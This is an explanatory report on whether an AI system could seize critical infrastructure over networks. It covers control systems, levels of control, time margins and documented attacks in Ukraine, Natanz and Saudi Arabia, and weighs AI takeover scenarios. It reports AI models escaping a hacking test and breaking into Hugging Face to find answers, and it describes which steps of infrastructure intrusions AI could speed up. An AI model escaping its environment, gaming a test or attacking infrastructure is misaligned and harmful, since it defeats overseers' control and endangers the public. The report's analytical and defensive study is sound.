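# Which critical infrastructure an AI system could take over remotely

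## What seizing infrastructure would mean, and how infrastructure is controlled

Critical infrastructure means the services a society cannot go without for long, such as electricity, drinking water, heating, fuel, transport and communications. The US government lists sixteen critical infrastructure sectors. Computers run much of the equipment behind these services, and operators often work many kilometres from the pumps and switches they control. An intruder who gets into the same networks might therefore be able to control the equipment too. The question is how far an AI system could do this using only networks, with no body and no helpers on site, and what would stop it.

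Part of the interest comes from writing about AI takeover. Holden Karnofsky's *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that if a huge and fast-growing population of skilled humans on another planet set out to bring down civilisation using only the internet, people on Earth should worry, and that they should worry about a large number of AIs without bodies for the same reason. How well the analogy applies to a power grid depends on how much of the grid can be reached over the internet. A paper for the AI safety summit that Britain hosted in 2023 described a different route, Gizmodo reported, in which people hand critical roles to an AI with bad aims and find out too late that they cannot stop it, because it already controls critical infrastructure. Gizmodo thought anything of the kind highly unlikely "given the current technological reality". Since then, AI systems' hacking skill has improved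 a good deal, while the physical equipment has changed much less.

Security officials have warned about attackers who use AI. In Axios' *The Big One* (2026), a survey of the cyberattacks that experts fear most, former US defence secretary Leon Panetta worried that AI would help adversaries penetrate sensitive systems faster, cut the power and perhaps disable the backups as well. In August 2026, US agencies warned of AI-generated scripts aimed at equipment that water and energy companies use, according to *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks* (Greig, 2026). *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) reported that by December the US cybersecurity agency CISA had responded to "numerous" attacks that used automated AI tools, including some on infrastructure organisations.

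### From the sensor to the control room

At a station that pumps water up to a tank above a town, a sensor measures the water level in the tank. An industrial controller, a small, rugged computer often called a PLC, compares the reading with its set points, the levels at which pumping should start and stop. It switches the pump motor on or off, the level changes, the sensor sends a new reading, and the cycle repeats. NIST, the US standards institute, calls this a control loop in its 2023 guide to operational technology, the general name for computers and networks that monitor and run physical equipment. Some loops repeat every few milliseconds and others every few minutes. The pumping loop can run without a person or an outside connection. If the station loses contact with headquarters, it will usually keep filling the tank by its last settings, provided the level reading still arrives.

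An electrical substation, where a grid changes voltage and routes power, works the same way. Sensors measure voltage and current, and controllers open or close breakers, which are very large switches. This has to be automated because a breaker must open within a fraction of a second of a fault, and no human could do that reliably.

A utility may own hundreds of such sites. Its operators watch them from a control room through a supervisory control system (often called SCADA), software that collects and displays readings and sends the operators' commands back to the sites. Operators can use it to start a pump, open a breaker or change a set point. Each site may be linked to the control room by cable, telephone line, radio or satellite. Some installations only monitor. They send readings to a person, who decides what to do, and their sensors are not connected to any valve or motor. An intruder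 in one of these systems can mislead that person but cannot use the system to operate equipment.

Two further safeguards are separate from this chain. Dangerous processes often have a safety system, separate equipment that brings the process to a safe state when a pressure, temperature or other limit is passed. Field crews also inspect and repair the sites, and can often run them by hand. NIST lists manual mode, with humans in complete control, as one of the three basic ways to set up a control system. In practice, utilities differ in how much they can still run by hand, and doing so requires staff who still know how.

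Outsiders get in where this chain connects to other networks. A utility's office staff need production figures for billing and planning, so someone connects the office computers to the control network. Vendors want remote access so they can diagnose faults without sending an engineer. A remote pumping station may have no cable connection, and a cellular modem is the cheap way to reach it. Without a gateway in front of the modem, the controller behind it can become internet-exposed, meaning anyone on the public internet can reach it directly. NIST advises separating office and control networks and requiring more than a password for remote access.

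Operational technology is becoming more connected. NCSC's *Secure Connectivity Principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, guidance that Britain's cyber security agency issued with foreign partners in January 2026, attributes this to the pursuit of efficiency through remote monitoring, remote administration and predictive maintenance. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026), one of the partners, adds that many of these systems were designed for safety and reliability, not cyber security. A controller may run for decades, so plenty of equipment now on a network was built when only someone on site could access it.

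### Access, disruption, command and seizure

News reports use "hacked" for anything from a stolen password to a blackout. Four levels of control keep the cases apart:

- Access: an intruder can reach a system but has not changed what the equipment does.
- Disruption: an intruder stops equipment, or stops operators from seeing or commanding it.
- Command: an intruder makes equipment do what the intruder chooses.
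- Seizure: an intruder keeps command despite the operator's efforts to regain it.

An intruder needs only one of many weak points to gain access. To disrupt the infrastructure, the intruder must also reach a machine that the process or its operators depend on, and be able to alter it. This doesn't take much knowledge of water or electricity, because a control-room computer that no longer starts is useless regardless of what it controlled.

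To command a plant, an intruder has to learn what each signal means there, how the process responds, and when the controller's own logic or a safety system will step in. Even neighbouring waterworks may have quite different control layouts. The need for this knowledge has long been a barrier, but AI seems to be lowering it. A security specialist told Sabin (2026), in *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities*, that attackers once had to obtain the devices or study technical manuals; AI now reduces the time and expertise they need, though the weaknesses they exploit are mostly the old ones. Even without AI, an intruder with access to a small site may need little extra knowledge to command it if the operator screen is simple and clearly labelled.

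To seize infrastructure, an intruder has to keep control of it while the operators try to take it back. Operators who notice that a pump is running abnormally can disconnect the site, reload its settings from a backup or send a crew to work the pump by hand, and an intruder who exists only on the network cannot physically stop them. Whether a very capable AI could get round this, by hiding or by making people afraid to disconnect it, is disputed.

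The levels apply to individual pieces of equipment, so controlling one pump is far from controlling a city's water supply. According to NIST, thousands of public and private utilities and rural cooperatives supply electricity in the United States, using equipment of many makes and ages. An AI trying to seize the whole grid would have to succeed at many different utilities, or find a component or supplier that many of them share.

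A higher level does not always mean more harm, either. Causing a blackout requires only disruption, and the harm is the same whether or not the intruder could also have restored power. Catastrophe scenarios differ in whether they require seizure. *GPT-2030 and catastrophic drives*, an essay built around four imagined disasters, counts the permanent loss of key societal infrastructure as a catastrophe comparable in scale to extinction. An AI could in principle cause that loss without seizing anything, by doing damage that nobody could repair. The scenario in the 2023 summit paper does require seizure, because the AI there is safe from shutdown only as long as it keeps control of services that people depend on.

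### Time margin

The harm from a disruption depends heavily on how long the service can continue after its controls fail. Storage, inertia and reserves all lengthen that time.

Suppose the tank above the town holds 2 million litres and the town uses 100,000 litres an hour. If the pumps stop while the tank is full, the water lasts

2,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 20 hours.

In general, the margin in hours is V ÷ (D − S), where V is the volume in store, D is hourly demand and S is the hourly inflow. If the pumps run at half strength and deliver 50,000 litres an hour, the tank loses only 50,000 litres an hour and lasts 40 hours. If the tank was only 60 per cent full when the pumps stopped completely, the town has 12 hours. A crew that needs three hours to drive out and start the pumps by hand would arrive well within any of these margins, and residents may never know anything happened. The real margin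 is somewhat shorter because demand peaks in the morning, pressure can drop before the tank is empty, and fire brigades need a reserve. A full tank also doesn't help if the problem is water quality.

An electricity grid has very little storage comparable to the water tank. Supply and demand have to balance from second to second, and the main natural cushion is the energy in the spinning rotors of large generators, which equals a few seconds of their output. Batteries and fast reserves extend this, but they have to be activated automatically because people are too slow. In a scenario NIST describes, which involves no intruder, a communications failure leaves operators unable to monitor or control part of the network, a large generating unit goes offline, the imbalance spreads, and the blackout reaches refineries, pipelines and water treatment works. Staff at a waterworks may be able to prevent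 an outage after an attack has begun, but grid operators depend on automatic protection to contain the fault and mostly work on restoring service afterwards.

The two margins are connected because the town's pumps run on electricity. A blackout starts the 20-hour countdown even if no one has interfered with the waterworks.

### Who, or what, is acting

AI can take part in an intrusion in three ways, which people often confuse in public discussion. A person can carry out the attack themselves, using AI as a tool to write code or explain a manual. A person can also leave most of the intrusion to an AI agent, a system that plans and takes a long series of actions by itself. Or an AI can act against everyone's wishes, including those of its developer and of whoever gave it its task.

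The August 2026 warning concerned unidentified people using AI as a tool, with AI-generated scripts supporting what Greig describes as reconnaissance and the development of capabilities. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), a public notice of 5 December, describes AI agents working under human direction. It reports largely automated campaigns since at least October against organisations in several infrastructure sectors. The phases it lists run from reconnaissance to data theft, which falls short of controlling a utility's physical equipment. US agencies now use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" because an executive order requires it, as Skinner explains, so the term in the title does not indicate how capable the systems were.

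The clearest case so far of an AI acting against everyone's wishes did not involve infrastructure of this sort. In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a test of hacking ability, with some of their safeguards deliberately reduced, got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to find the answers. OpenAI (2026) says that the models were pursuing "a rather narrow testing goal" and that Hugging Face's security team detected and stopped them. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, says that similar behaviour inside a hospital or a power grid could have been much worse. That is plausible, but the incident shows only that the models could gain access to a real company's systems without being asked to, not what they could have done with a pump or a breaker.

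The boundaries can blur during a single attack. Paul Nakasone, a former head of the US National Security Agency, suggested to Axios that a state that had broken into systems vital to food or water might lose control of its AI agent and cause an unintended outage. He also said that states hold back from attacking the United States directly because they expect it to respond, and not only in cyberspace. The prospect of a response may not deter an agent that its owner no longer controls.

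The equipment behaves the same way whoever sends the command, but the people responding need to know who sent it. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2025 exercise in which RAND, a US research organisation, explored this problem. Across four runs, about fifty players, including current and former US officials, acted as the president's senior security advisers. They first heard that a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and the controls of water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in game time, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were behind it.

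Before they knew this, the players could not settle on a response. If China was responsible, they saw an act of war and wanted to pre-empt further moves, for instance around Taiwan. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's help to lock down networks quickly. They could hardly do both, but they could agree on protective work that made sense in either case, such as hardening the defences around critical infrastructure. The discussions also pointed to a need for shutdown switches and manual backups, and the players wanted a list of the most vulnerable infrastructure so that they could unplug it in time. The scenario assumed that an AI could take command of water and power, so the exercise is no evidence that one could. It does show that experienced people turned to manual fallbacks without knowing how many exist.

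### Four questions for each case

Intrusions can be compared by asking of each one what the intruder reached, what changed physically, how long it lasted, and what ended it.

The town's pumping station shows why all four are needed. Suppose an intruder stops the pumps at midnight, when the tank is full, and a crew restarts them by hand at five in the morning. The intruder reached a controller, the pumps stood still for five hours, no tap ran dry, and people on site ended it. That is a disruption, and it ended well within the time margin. Now suppose the operators restart the pumps from the control room at one o'clock, the intruder stops them again, and this continues until the crew arrives at five and disconnects the station from the network. Again, no tap runs dry. But the intruder kept command for four hours against the operators' efforts, which is seizure, though only of one building.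 It would have become an emergency for the town if it had lasted past eight in the evening, when the tank would have run out.

The last question is the easiest to neglect. An intrusion may end because defenders forced the intruder out, because equipment tripped by itself, or because the intruder had finished and left. Only the first kind of case provides much evidence about whether an AI that wanted to stay could have done so.

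## Power and heat cut off in Ukraine, 2015 to 2024

The best-documented outages that intruders have caused over a network happened in Ukraine. Between 2015 and 2024, intruders cut off electricity there three times and heating once, and defenders foiled at least one more attempt. Investigators attribute the attacks on the grid to Sandworm, a unit of Russian military intelligence. They describe people carrying out the attacks and do not mention AI. The attacks therefore provide a baseline for what a skilled, well-funded human team can do to a grid remotely and how much effort it takes.

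### Three companies in one afternoon

At about 3:30 p.m. on 23 December 2015, operators at an electricity company in western Ukraine saw the cursors on their screens move by themselves and open the breakers at their substations. Intruders sent commands to a second company's substations at roughly the same time, and to a third's half an hour later. All three companies distributed power from the high-voltage grid to homes and businesses. About 225,000 customers lost power, according to CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, which draws on a US government team's interviews with company staff. A customer is a household or business with its own connection, so more people than that lost power. Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) puts the number of substations affected at over 50.

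The intruders used stolen passwords and the companies' own control software. They also changed passwords so that the operators could not log back in (Sobczak and Behr, 2016, *Inside the Ukrainian hack that put U.S. grid on high alert*). This was briefly a seizure, because the operators tried to take their controls back and failed. At the company serving the region around Kyiv, the intrusion ran from 15:30 to 16:30 and every customer had power again by 18:56, according to *Confirmation of a Coordinated Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid*, an early analysis by SANS, a US security training institute. Elsewhere the outage lasted up to six hours.

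Before they left, the intruders wrecked the devices that linked the control rooms to the substations and erased the disks of many computers. They also flooded a call centre with calls. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by SANS and E-ISAC, the North American electricity industry's centre for sharing security information, likens the wrecked links to blown bridges. Without the links, the intruders could not send commands to the substations either, so they gave up control in exchange for a longer disruption. The 2015 attack is therefore poor evidence of how long they could have kept control if they had wanted to.

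Someone had to open the breakers to cause the blackout, because erasing the computers would not have cut the power by itself. When a distribution company loses its supervisory control system, the breakers stay as they are and power keeps flowing. SANS's analyst had seen many such failures without an outage.

The harm was small, partly through luck. The day was unusually warm for December, with temperatures rising above 10 °C in much of Ukraine, and hospitals had backup generators. E-ISAC and SANS rate the effect on Ukraine's power system as low, though the three companies would probably rate it higher.

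The basic facts are well established. SANS's team was sceptical at first, because utilities often find unrelated malware after an ordinary fault and blame it. Malware samples and interviews with operators convinced the team, which gave the claim of a cyberattack its top credibility rating. The details are less certain. The US government team could not examine the technical evidence independently, and nobody had recorded the network traffic. Early reports could confirm only 27 substations. Accounts also differ on how long the outage lasted, and a second study, Idaho National Laboratory's *Baltavia Substation Power Outage* (2020), gives less than four hours.

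### Why crews could switch the power back on

An intruder who opens a breaker usually doesn't damage it, so it only needs to be closed again. Field staff drove to the substations, switched the controls from automatic to manual, and closed the breakers by hand. Manual mode also prevented anyone still on the network from operating the equipment.

Crews could restore power by hand because much of the equipment dated from the Soviet era and had manual controls, E&E News reported in 2016. A US official praised "the folks who got in trucks and knew where to go". They knew because they had plenty of practice with outages caused by lightning and worn-out equipment. The high-voltage grid was also still running, so power was available at each breaker and nobody had to restart a dead grid, which is much harder.

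The number of crews matters as much as the equipment. Suppose crews must visit fifty substations and each visit takes an hour, including the drive. Ten crews would finish in five hours and five crews in ten. If the sites were farther apart and each visit took two hours, ten crews would need ten hours. Marty Edwards, who then ran the US government's team for industrial control security, told E&E News that manual control is easier to maintain with staff in one small region than with staff scattered across several states. SANS doubted that utilities more dependent on automation could restore large parts of their networks manually.

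Some US specialists wanted to bring back manual operation. Three who wrote a paper on simpler grid controls proposed rehiring on-site operators for the most important sites, or installing backup controls that nobody can reprogram. One of them remembered "Fred", who used to sleep at the substation and would change a setting when someone told him to. Cris Thomas, a security strategist, called it "a step backward" to pursue manual operation at the expense of cyber defence. Manual operation and cyber defence do compete for money, but in Ukraine the cyber defences had already failed when the crews set out.

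Restoring power did not repair the control systems. Idaho National Laboratory found that the companies still could not operate their breakers remotely more than two months later, and *Ten Years After Ukraine's Power Grid Cyberattack* says they went without automation for almost a year. Lee and Conway, who wrote that paper and both investigated the attack at the time, think people misread the six-hour recovery as a defensive success. For months, the companies had to send someone out for any routine switching. The same kind of attack would have been harder to repeat during that time, because little equipment could still be controlled remotely, and a severe storm would have been a bigger worry.

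### An hour in Kyiv, and an attempt at lasting damage

At 23:53 on 17 December 2016, a substation north of Kyiv lost power. It was part of the high-voltage transmission grid, so it carried far more power than any of the substations hit the year before. The outage cut 200 megawatts, about a fifth of what Kyiv was using at the time. The head of the grid company told Reuters that a blackout of this kind was "very, very rare", according to IBTimes UK's *Ukraine investigates possible cyberattack on power grid in Kiev*.

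This grid company also switched to manual operation, and it began restoring supply within 30 minutes, according to Slowik (2018), a researcher at the industrial security company Dragos. Power was fully back after about an hour and a quarter. The outage affected fewer customers than in 2015 but cut off a larger load. There is no public record of how long the grid company then worked with degraded controls.

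The main change was that software sent the commands. By Lee and Conway's account, it could do in 45 seconds what had taken 20 people 45 minutes in 2015. The attackers had turned what they knew about grid equipment into a program they could adapt for other substations.

Most people saw the attack as a repeat of 2015 with better tools until Slowik reassessed it two years later. After opening the breakers, the malware had also tried to disable protective relays, the devices that detect a dangerous current and disconnect equipment before it burns. If this had worked, crews would have restored power to unprotected equipment. Dragos concluded that the blackout was only a first step and that the attackers most likely wanted physical destruction. The attempt failed and caused no lasting damage.

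There is good evidence of what the malware tried to do, but weaker evidence of its purpose. ESET, a Slovak security company, had noticed the relay component in 2017 and hinted that its makers might be after physical damage. Information Professionals Association's *New clues show how Russia's grid hackers aimed for physical destruction* recounts that people were puzzled because the attackers had only turned the power off, without causing the kind of surge that a disabled relay would make worse. Slowik's explanation fits because a surge could come later, when the power returned, but he inferred the intention from the order of the steps. Nobody knows whether anything would have broken that night, since damage required a fault or an overload while the protection was down. Dragos sells defences against such attacks, which is a reason for some caution, though it claims only "possible" destruction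 in its own summary.

If Slowik is right, the attackers had found the weak point in Ukraine's recovery, which relied on switching the power back on by hand. That works only while the equipment behind the switch is intact, and a burnt-out transformer can take months to replace.

### The wartime attacks

Sandworm attacked again in April 2022, some weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion. Ukraine's computer emergency team and ESET announced that the group had targeted high-voltage substations. Packet Storm's *Sandworm Hackers Attempted A Third Blackout In Ukraine* describes the attack as a return to the methods of 2016. This is the only one of the five cases in which defenders stopped the attack before it caused an outage.

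The group succeeded six months later. On 10 October 2022 it caused an unplanned outage at a Ukrainian organisation's substations, probably by opening breakers, while Russian missiles were hitting infrastructure across the country. Proska, Wolfram and colleagues (2023) at Mandiant, the security company that responded to the incident, describe the attack in *Sandworm Disrupts Power in Ukraine Using a Novel Attack Against Operational Technology*. Two days after the outage, the intruders erased office computers but left the control system alone, which Mandiant found odd and thought might reflect poor coordination within the group.

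Mandiant did not publish the number of customers affected, the length of the outage or how the power came back, so it is impossible to tell whether this attack achieved more than the earlier ones. Investigators could not recover the commands. The tool may have been ready three weeks earlier, which suggests that the intruders were waiting for the strikes, and the victim's city was among those hit. But Proska and colleagues say they lack the evidence to assess a link.

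In January 2024, intruders tampered with the controllers of Lviv's district heating company. Like similar companies in many Ukrainian cities, it pipes hot water from central plants to apartment blocks. The hot water stopped flowing, and over 600 apartment buildings went without heating for two days in freezing weather, according to Cybersecurity Help's *New FrostyGoop ICS malware left over 600 apartment buildings in Ukraine without heat*, which relies on a Dragos investigation.

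Ukraine's security service described a less severe outage, telling The Record that "more than 600 households" had temporarily lost heat and hot water, that services were quickly restored and that the company kept operating as usual. Six hundred households might be 1,500 people, whereas 600 apartment buildings could house tens of thousands. Local media said the failure affected residents of Sykhiv, a district of about 100,000 people, which fits the higher figure better. The security service did not say whether crews restored the heat by hand or from the control room, or whether the company had to work with degraded controls afterwards.

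People feel a heating outage later than a power outage, because walls and radiators stay warm for a while after the hot water stops. A short interruption might have gone almost unnoticed, but this one lasted two days in January. It was the longest loss of service in the series, even though the target was a municipal heating company rather than the national grid.

### Missiles and drones have done much more

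Russia has also attacked Ukraine's energy supply with explosives, which allows a rough comparison with the cyberattacks. On the day of the October 2022 outage, it fired 84 cruise missiles and 24 drones, according to Urgent Communications' *Sandworm cyberattackers down Ukrainian power grid during missile strikes*. The effects of such strikes were worst in January 2026. President Zelensky said on 20 January that over a million people in Kyiv had gone days without electricity and that more than 4,000 apartment buildings had no heating, Novaya Gazeta Europe (2026) reported.

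E-ISAC and SANS recommend judging an outage by both its scale and its duration. If each of the 225,000 customers in 2015 stands for 2.5 people, and all of them were out for the full six hours, the total is

225,000 × 2.5 × 6 ≈ 3.4 million person-hours.

One million people without power for two days comes to 48 million person-hours, about fourteen times the earlier total. That total is somewhat high, since many customers got their power back sooner, and the 48 million covers only two days of a crisis that lasted weeks.

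The recovery was also slower. Two days after Zelensky spoke, about 3,000 buildings in Kyiv were still cold by the mayor's count, or 2,600 according to DW. One resident wrote that her flat had been at 13 or 14 °C for five days. The mayor estimated that 600,000 people had left the capital since the start of the month. Destroyed transformers and boilers need replacing, and the next strike may hit the replacements too.

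Comparing the intrusions with the missile campaign somewhat understates what hackers could do, because Russia spent far more on the missiles and the 2015 attack may never have been meant to do serious harm. Vlad Styran, a Ukrainian security specialist, told Sobczak and Behr that it looked like a demonstration or a field test, and that attackers who wanted to do harm would have chosen completely different targets. Future intrusions could therefore cause worse outages than those so far. But since 2022 Russia has badly wanted Ukraine's grid to fail, and it has still relied mainly on missiles despite having a team with years of practice at breaking into the grid. The most likely reason is that missiles destroy equipment, while the intrusions so far have mostly operated switches.

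To match the missile damage in Kyiv, an AI that could act only over networks would have to make the equipment destroy itself, which the 2016 attackers apparently tried and failed to do.

### Which part of the work AI could shorten

The outages were brief, but the intruders had been inside the networks for months beforehand. In 2015 they had access for more than six months before they opened a breaker. Idaho National Laboratory traces the likely first step, a wave of deceptive emails, to May 2014, 575 days before the outage. The Lviv intruders had been in the heating company's network since April 2023, nine months before the heat went off, according to WIRED's *How Russia-Linked Malware Cut Heat to 600 Ukrainian Buildings in Deep Winter* (2024). In the October 2022 case, the intrusion began in June or earlier, and the part of the attack aimed at the control system may have taken as little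 as two months to develop.

However, intruders spend some of their months of access waiting for someone to type a useful password or for a politically convenient date. An AI can do little to shorten these waits.

An AI system could help more with the writing and the studying. After the 2015 attack, Ukrainian energy companies received an email made to look as if it came from the national grid company. Styran thought it was so good that it must have taken either a lot of work or an insider. A language model can write such an email in seconds if it has examples of the style. The three companies attacked in 2015 also used three different systems to manage their networks, and the intruders had to learn them all. E-ISAC and SANS considered this patient study the attackers' greatest strength, ahead of their tools or expertise. Much of it consists of reading screens, documents and manuals, which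 AI is good at.

Testing is harder to shorten. E-ISAC and SANS were highly confident that the attackers tested their destructive software before using it, probably on their own equipment. An AI without a body would have to get someone to buy and connect such equipment, or rely on a simulation.

AI agents could replace the 20 people who carried out the 2015 attack, but ordinary software had largely done so by 2016. The 2016 outage still ended sooner than the one in 2015. The comparison is loose because the 2016 outage involved only one substation, but the attackers' speed evidently did not determine how long people were without power.

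AI could make a bigger difference to how many companies an attacker can hit at once. A large human team managed three. If someone used AI agents to attack many neighbouring utilities on the same evening, or if an AI did so on its own initiative, each utility would need all its crews for its own repairs and could not lend any to the others. None of the Ukrainian attacks tested that scenario.

Shorter preparation would also give defenders less time to notice the intruders. Idaho National Laboratory counted 34 signs before the 2015 outage that staff had a good chance of spotting, spread over those 575 days. An AI that did the same work in a week might leave as many signs, or perhaps more if it were careless, but staff would have only that week to recognise them.

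## Natanz and a Saudi petrochemical plant: isolated and safety-protected sites

Intruders have made equipment destroy itself at least once, at Natanz, Iran's best-known uranium enrichment plant. The software, called Stuxnet, became public in 2010. It broke centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, even though the plant's controls were not connected to the internet. In 2017, intruders got into the safety system of a Saudi petrochemical plant. Dangerous sites rely most on isolation and independent safety equipment, and in these attacks each defence failed at least partly. People planned and carried out both attacks, with no reported use of AI.

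### A thousand broken centrifuges

The damage at Natanz has only been estimated. Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges there in late 2009 or early 2010, and Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) inferred in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* that they had broken. Centrifuges of this type often break, but the losses were higher than expected. The Cato Institute, a US think tank, puts the number at about 980, or one-fifth of the plant's total. The Iran Times quotes a count of 9,000 installed machines from a 2011 report by Albright's institute, and 980 would be closer to one-ninth of that. The one-fifth figure may be based only on the machines that were running.

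Staff at Natanz didn't realise they were under attack. The control room showed normal readings and managers blamed human error, according to *The technopolitics of cybersecurity* (Aanonsen, 2025). The software's makers controlled the centrifuges, but this was not a seizure, because the operators didn't know they had lost control and so never tried to regain it.

Most accounts agree that a person carried Stuxnet into Natanz, but they differ on who and how. SecurityWeek's *Dutch Engineer Used Water Pump to Get Billion-Dollar Stuxnet Malware* summarises an investigation by the newspaper De Volkskrant, which found that Dutch intelligence had recruited a Dutch engineer working in Dubai. He reportedly installed a water pump at Natanz with the software on it. *Dutch National Sabotaged Nuclear Facility in Iran* (Aksunger, 2024) dates the installation to 2007. Earlier reports attributed the delivery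 to an Iranian engineer or a USB stick. Ralph Langner, who analysed Stuxnet in depth, objected that "a water pump cannot carry a copy of Stuxnet". It is also unclear whether the Dutch engineer knew what he was bringing in.

De Volkskrant's sources said development cost one to two billion dollars, a figure they attributed to a former head of the CIA. Two well-known security researchers doubt that figure.

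### The dispute over the delay

Early estimates were that Stuxnet had set Iran's nuclear programme back by three to five years. US officials claimed eighteen months to two years, according to *Stuxnet*, an article in a student journal. Later estimates fell to a matter of months, and some researchers doubt that it caused any meaningful delay.

The sceptics' best evidence is that Iran's production of low-enriched uranium rose from 80 to 120 kilograms a month during the period of the attack, according to inspectors' figures cited by the Cato Institute. Ivanka Barzashka, then at King's College London, argued in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* that the claim of a stalled programme "is easily refuted". Infosecurity Magazine's *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran's nuclear program?* reported that she even thought Stuxnet had been "of net benefit to Iran".

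Output rose, but it might have risen faster without the attack. According to the 2011 report quoted in the Iran Times, Stuxnet slowed the plant's expansion in 2010 but did not delay the build-up of enriched uranium. This seems the most plausible reading. The same report estimated that Iran had materials for only 12,000 to 15,000 centrifuges of this type in total. With 9,000 installed and 1,000 broken, it could build only another 2,000 to 5,000, so losing 1,000 mattered more than the production figures suggest. Albright also told CBS News that the attack had "hit their confidence".

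In June 2025, Israel and the United States attacked Natanz again, this time from the air. As in Ukraine, states with very capable hackers used explosives when they wanted to destroy a site.

### Two shutdowns in Saudi Arabia

On the evening of 4 August 2017, two emergency shutdown systems stopped part of Petro Rabigh, a refinery and petrochemical complex on the Red Sea. (Dark Reading's *Triton/Trisis Attack Was More Widespread Than Publicly Known* (2019) gives the date as 7 August.) The engineers in the control room saw nothing wrong, E&E News reported. The first such shutdown had happened on a Saturday in June, when a safety controller stopped part of the plant. Schneider Electric, which made the controller, tested it and found no fault.

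Julian Gutmanis, who worked on the response to the August shutdown, called the June investigation "insufficient" and said it gave the intruders two more months in the network. Schneider replied that its customer had not suspected an intrusion in June, and that disconnecting the controller from power had cleared its memory, so nobody could have found the cause in the laboratory.

A safety system has its own sensors, logic and means of acting on the process, as Industrial Cyber's *TRITON malware 'will likely continue' threatening ICS systems, global critical infrastructure sector* explains. At this plant, it could stop production without human approval. The intruders moved from the office network through the control network into the safety system, and their malware, Triton, gave them complete remote control of it, according to the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure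 Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022). Because the malware had bugs, several safety controllers detected an anomaly and shut the process down, putting the plant in a safe state.

Gutmanis said that the company "got lucky". The intruders made mistakes, but the controllers' design also helped, because they stopped the process when they detected an anomaly. Malware with fewer bugs might have stayed hidden, and AI systems have become very good at finding bugs. Plant operators shouldn't count on the same luck against an attacker who uses AI, or against an AI acting on its own, although either would still find it hard to test the malware properly.

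Nobody was hurt, but each affected unit lost at least a week of production. Gutmanis described the worst case as a release of toxic hydrogen sulphide or an explosion. E&E News compared it to the 2005 refinery explosion in Texas City, which killed 15 people. Disabling the safety system could lead to such an accident only if something also pushed the process into a dangerous condition, since a plant running normally doesn't need the system. Investigators concluded that the intruders had also breached the ordinary control system, so they might have been able to create that condition themselves.

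The intruders' intent is unknown. People close to the investigation told E&E News that they had not meant to cause the shutdowns and were keeping their access for later. The US government attributes the malware to a Russian state research institute. It charged one of the institute's employees with conspiring to damage the plant, according to the Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns*, but no court has tested the allegations.

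The intruders also tried to keep their access after the staff discovered them. The company changed passwords and added a second login step, but the intruders had anticipated this, and the first team of responders could not get them out. The FBI says the intruders later got into a file server to learn how the plant had responded. They evidently kept access for some time, though nothing suggests that they still controlled any equipment. The plant had already stopped, and responders could work on the safety controllers in person.

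### Protection that no network message can change

Engineers assume that any single protection can fail, so they put several between a fault and an accident. Some are computers, while others are springs, weights, wires or people.

| Layer | How it works | Can a network message change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Relief valve | A spring holds the valve shut until the pressure overcomes it | No |
| Mechanical overspeed trip | A weight on a turbine shaft moves outwards at a set speed and releases a catch that shuts off the steam | No, but many newer turbines use electronic trips instead |
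| Hard-wired interlock | A switch breaks an electrical circuit, for instance when a tank is too full, and the pump stops | No, someone has to rewire it, but many plants now have interlocks in software |
| Key switch | A controller accepts a new program only when someone has turned a physical key | A message cannot turn the key, but the switch is no help if staff leave it in the programming position |
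| Operators on site | Staff see, hear or smell trouble and press an emergency stop | No, but false readings can mislead them |
| Digital safety system | A separate computer reads its own sensors and stops the process | Yes, if an intruder can reach it and it accepts changes |

In Saudi Arabia, the intruders overwrote at least six safety controllers, but only ones whose key switches staff had left in programming mode. The FBI recommends regular checks on the keys and an alarm whenever a controller is in that mode. It also recommends locked cabinets, a separate network for the safety system, and a one-way link for any data that has to leave it. US agencies give water utilities similar advice about key switches.

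A simple calculation shows why the layers should be independent. Suppose the pressure in a vessel rises dangerously once every ten years, the safety system fails to respond one time in a hundred, and so does the relief valve. If the failures are unrelated, the vessel bursts with a frequency of

0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00001 per year,

or once in 100,000 years. Now suppose an intruder can raise the pressure at will and has disabled the safety system. The first two numbers no longer offer any protection, and a single attempt has a one in a hundred chance of bursting the vessel. The relief valve still stops 99 attempts out of 100, which is a great deal of protection from a piece of metal and a spring.

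The calculation holds only if the valve is large enough for whatever the intruder does, and designers usually size valves for accidents rather than sabotage. A relief valve also responds only to pressure, so it does not protect against a wrong mixture of chemicals or a pump running dry. Mechanical protection therefore guards mainly against dangers that someone foresaw when the plant was built.

The digital layers can test themselves, combine many readings and catch problems that a spring-loaded device cannot. But if the same intruder can change both the control system and the safety system, a plant has fewer independent layers than its drawings show.

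### Reactors, chemical plants and dams

US rules require nuclear plants to protect against cyberattack, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) inspects them. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Cybersecurity Inspection Program* (2026) covers 55 operating plants with 94 reactors. It states that the digital systems supporting safety and security are isolated from outside networks, including the internet. It also says that two rounds of inspections since 2022 found "hundreds of performance deficiencies". A deficiency is a failure to meet a requirement and doesn't mean that anyone broke in, but several per plant is a lot for a sector with some of the strictest rules.

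The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is cutting back its inspection programme, though the Inspector General still calls it "fundamentally robust". Under an executive order to reduce regulatory burdens, the NRC is moving from inspecting each plant every two years to every three, which lowers the number of inspections a year from 27 to 19. The inspection teams are also getting smaller, and eight of the 24 qualified inspectors have less than a year's experience.

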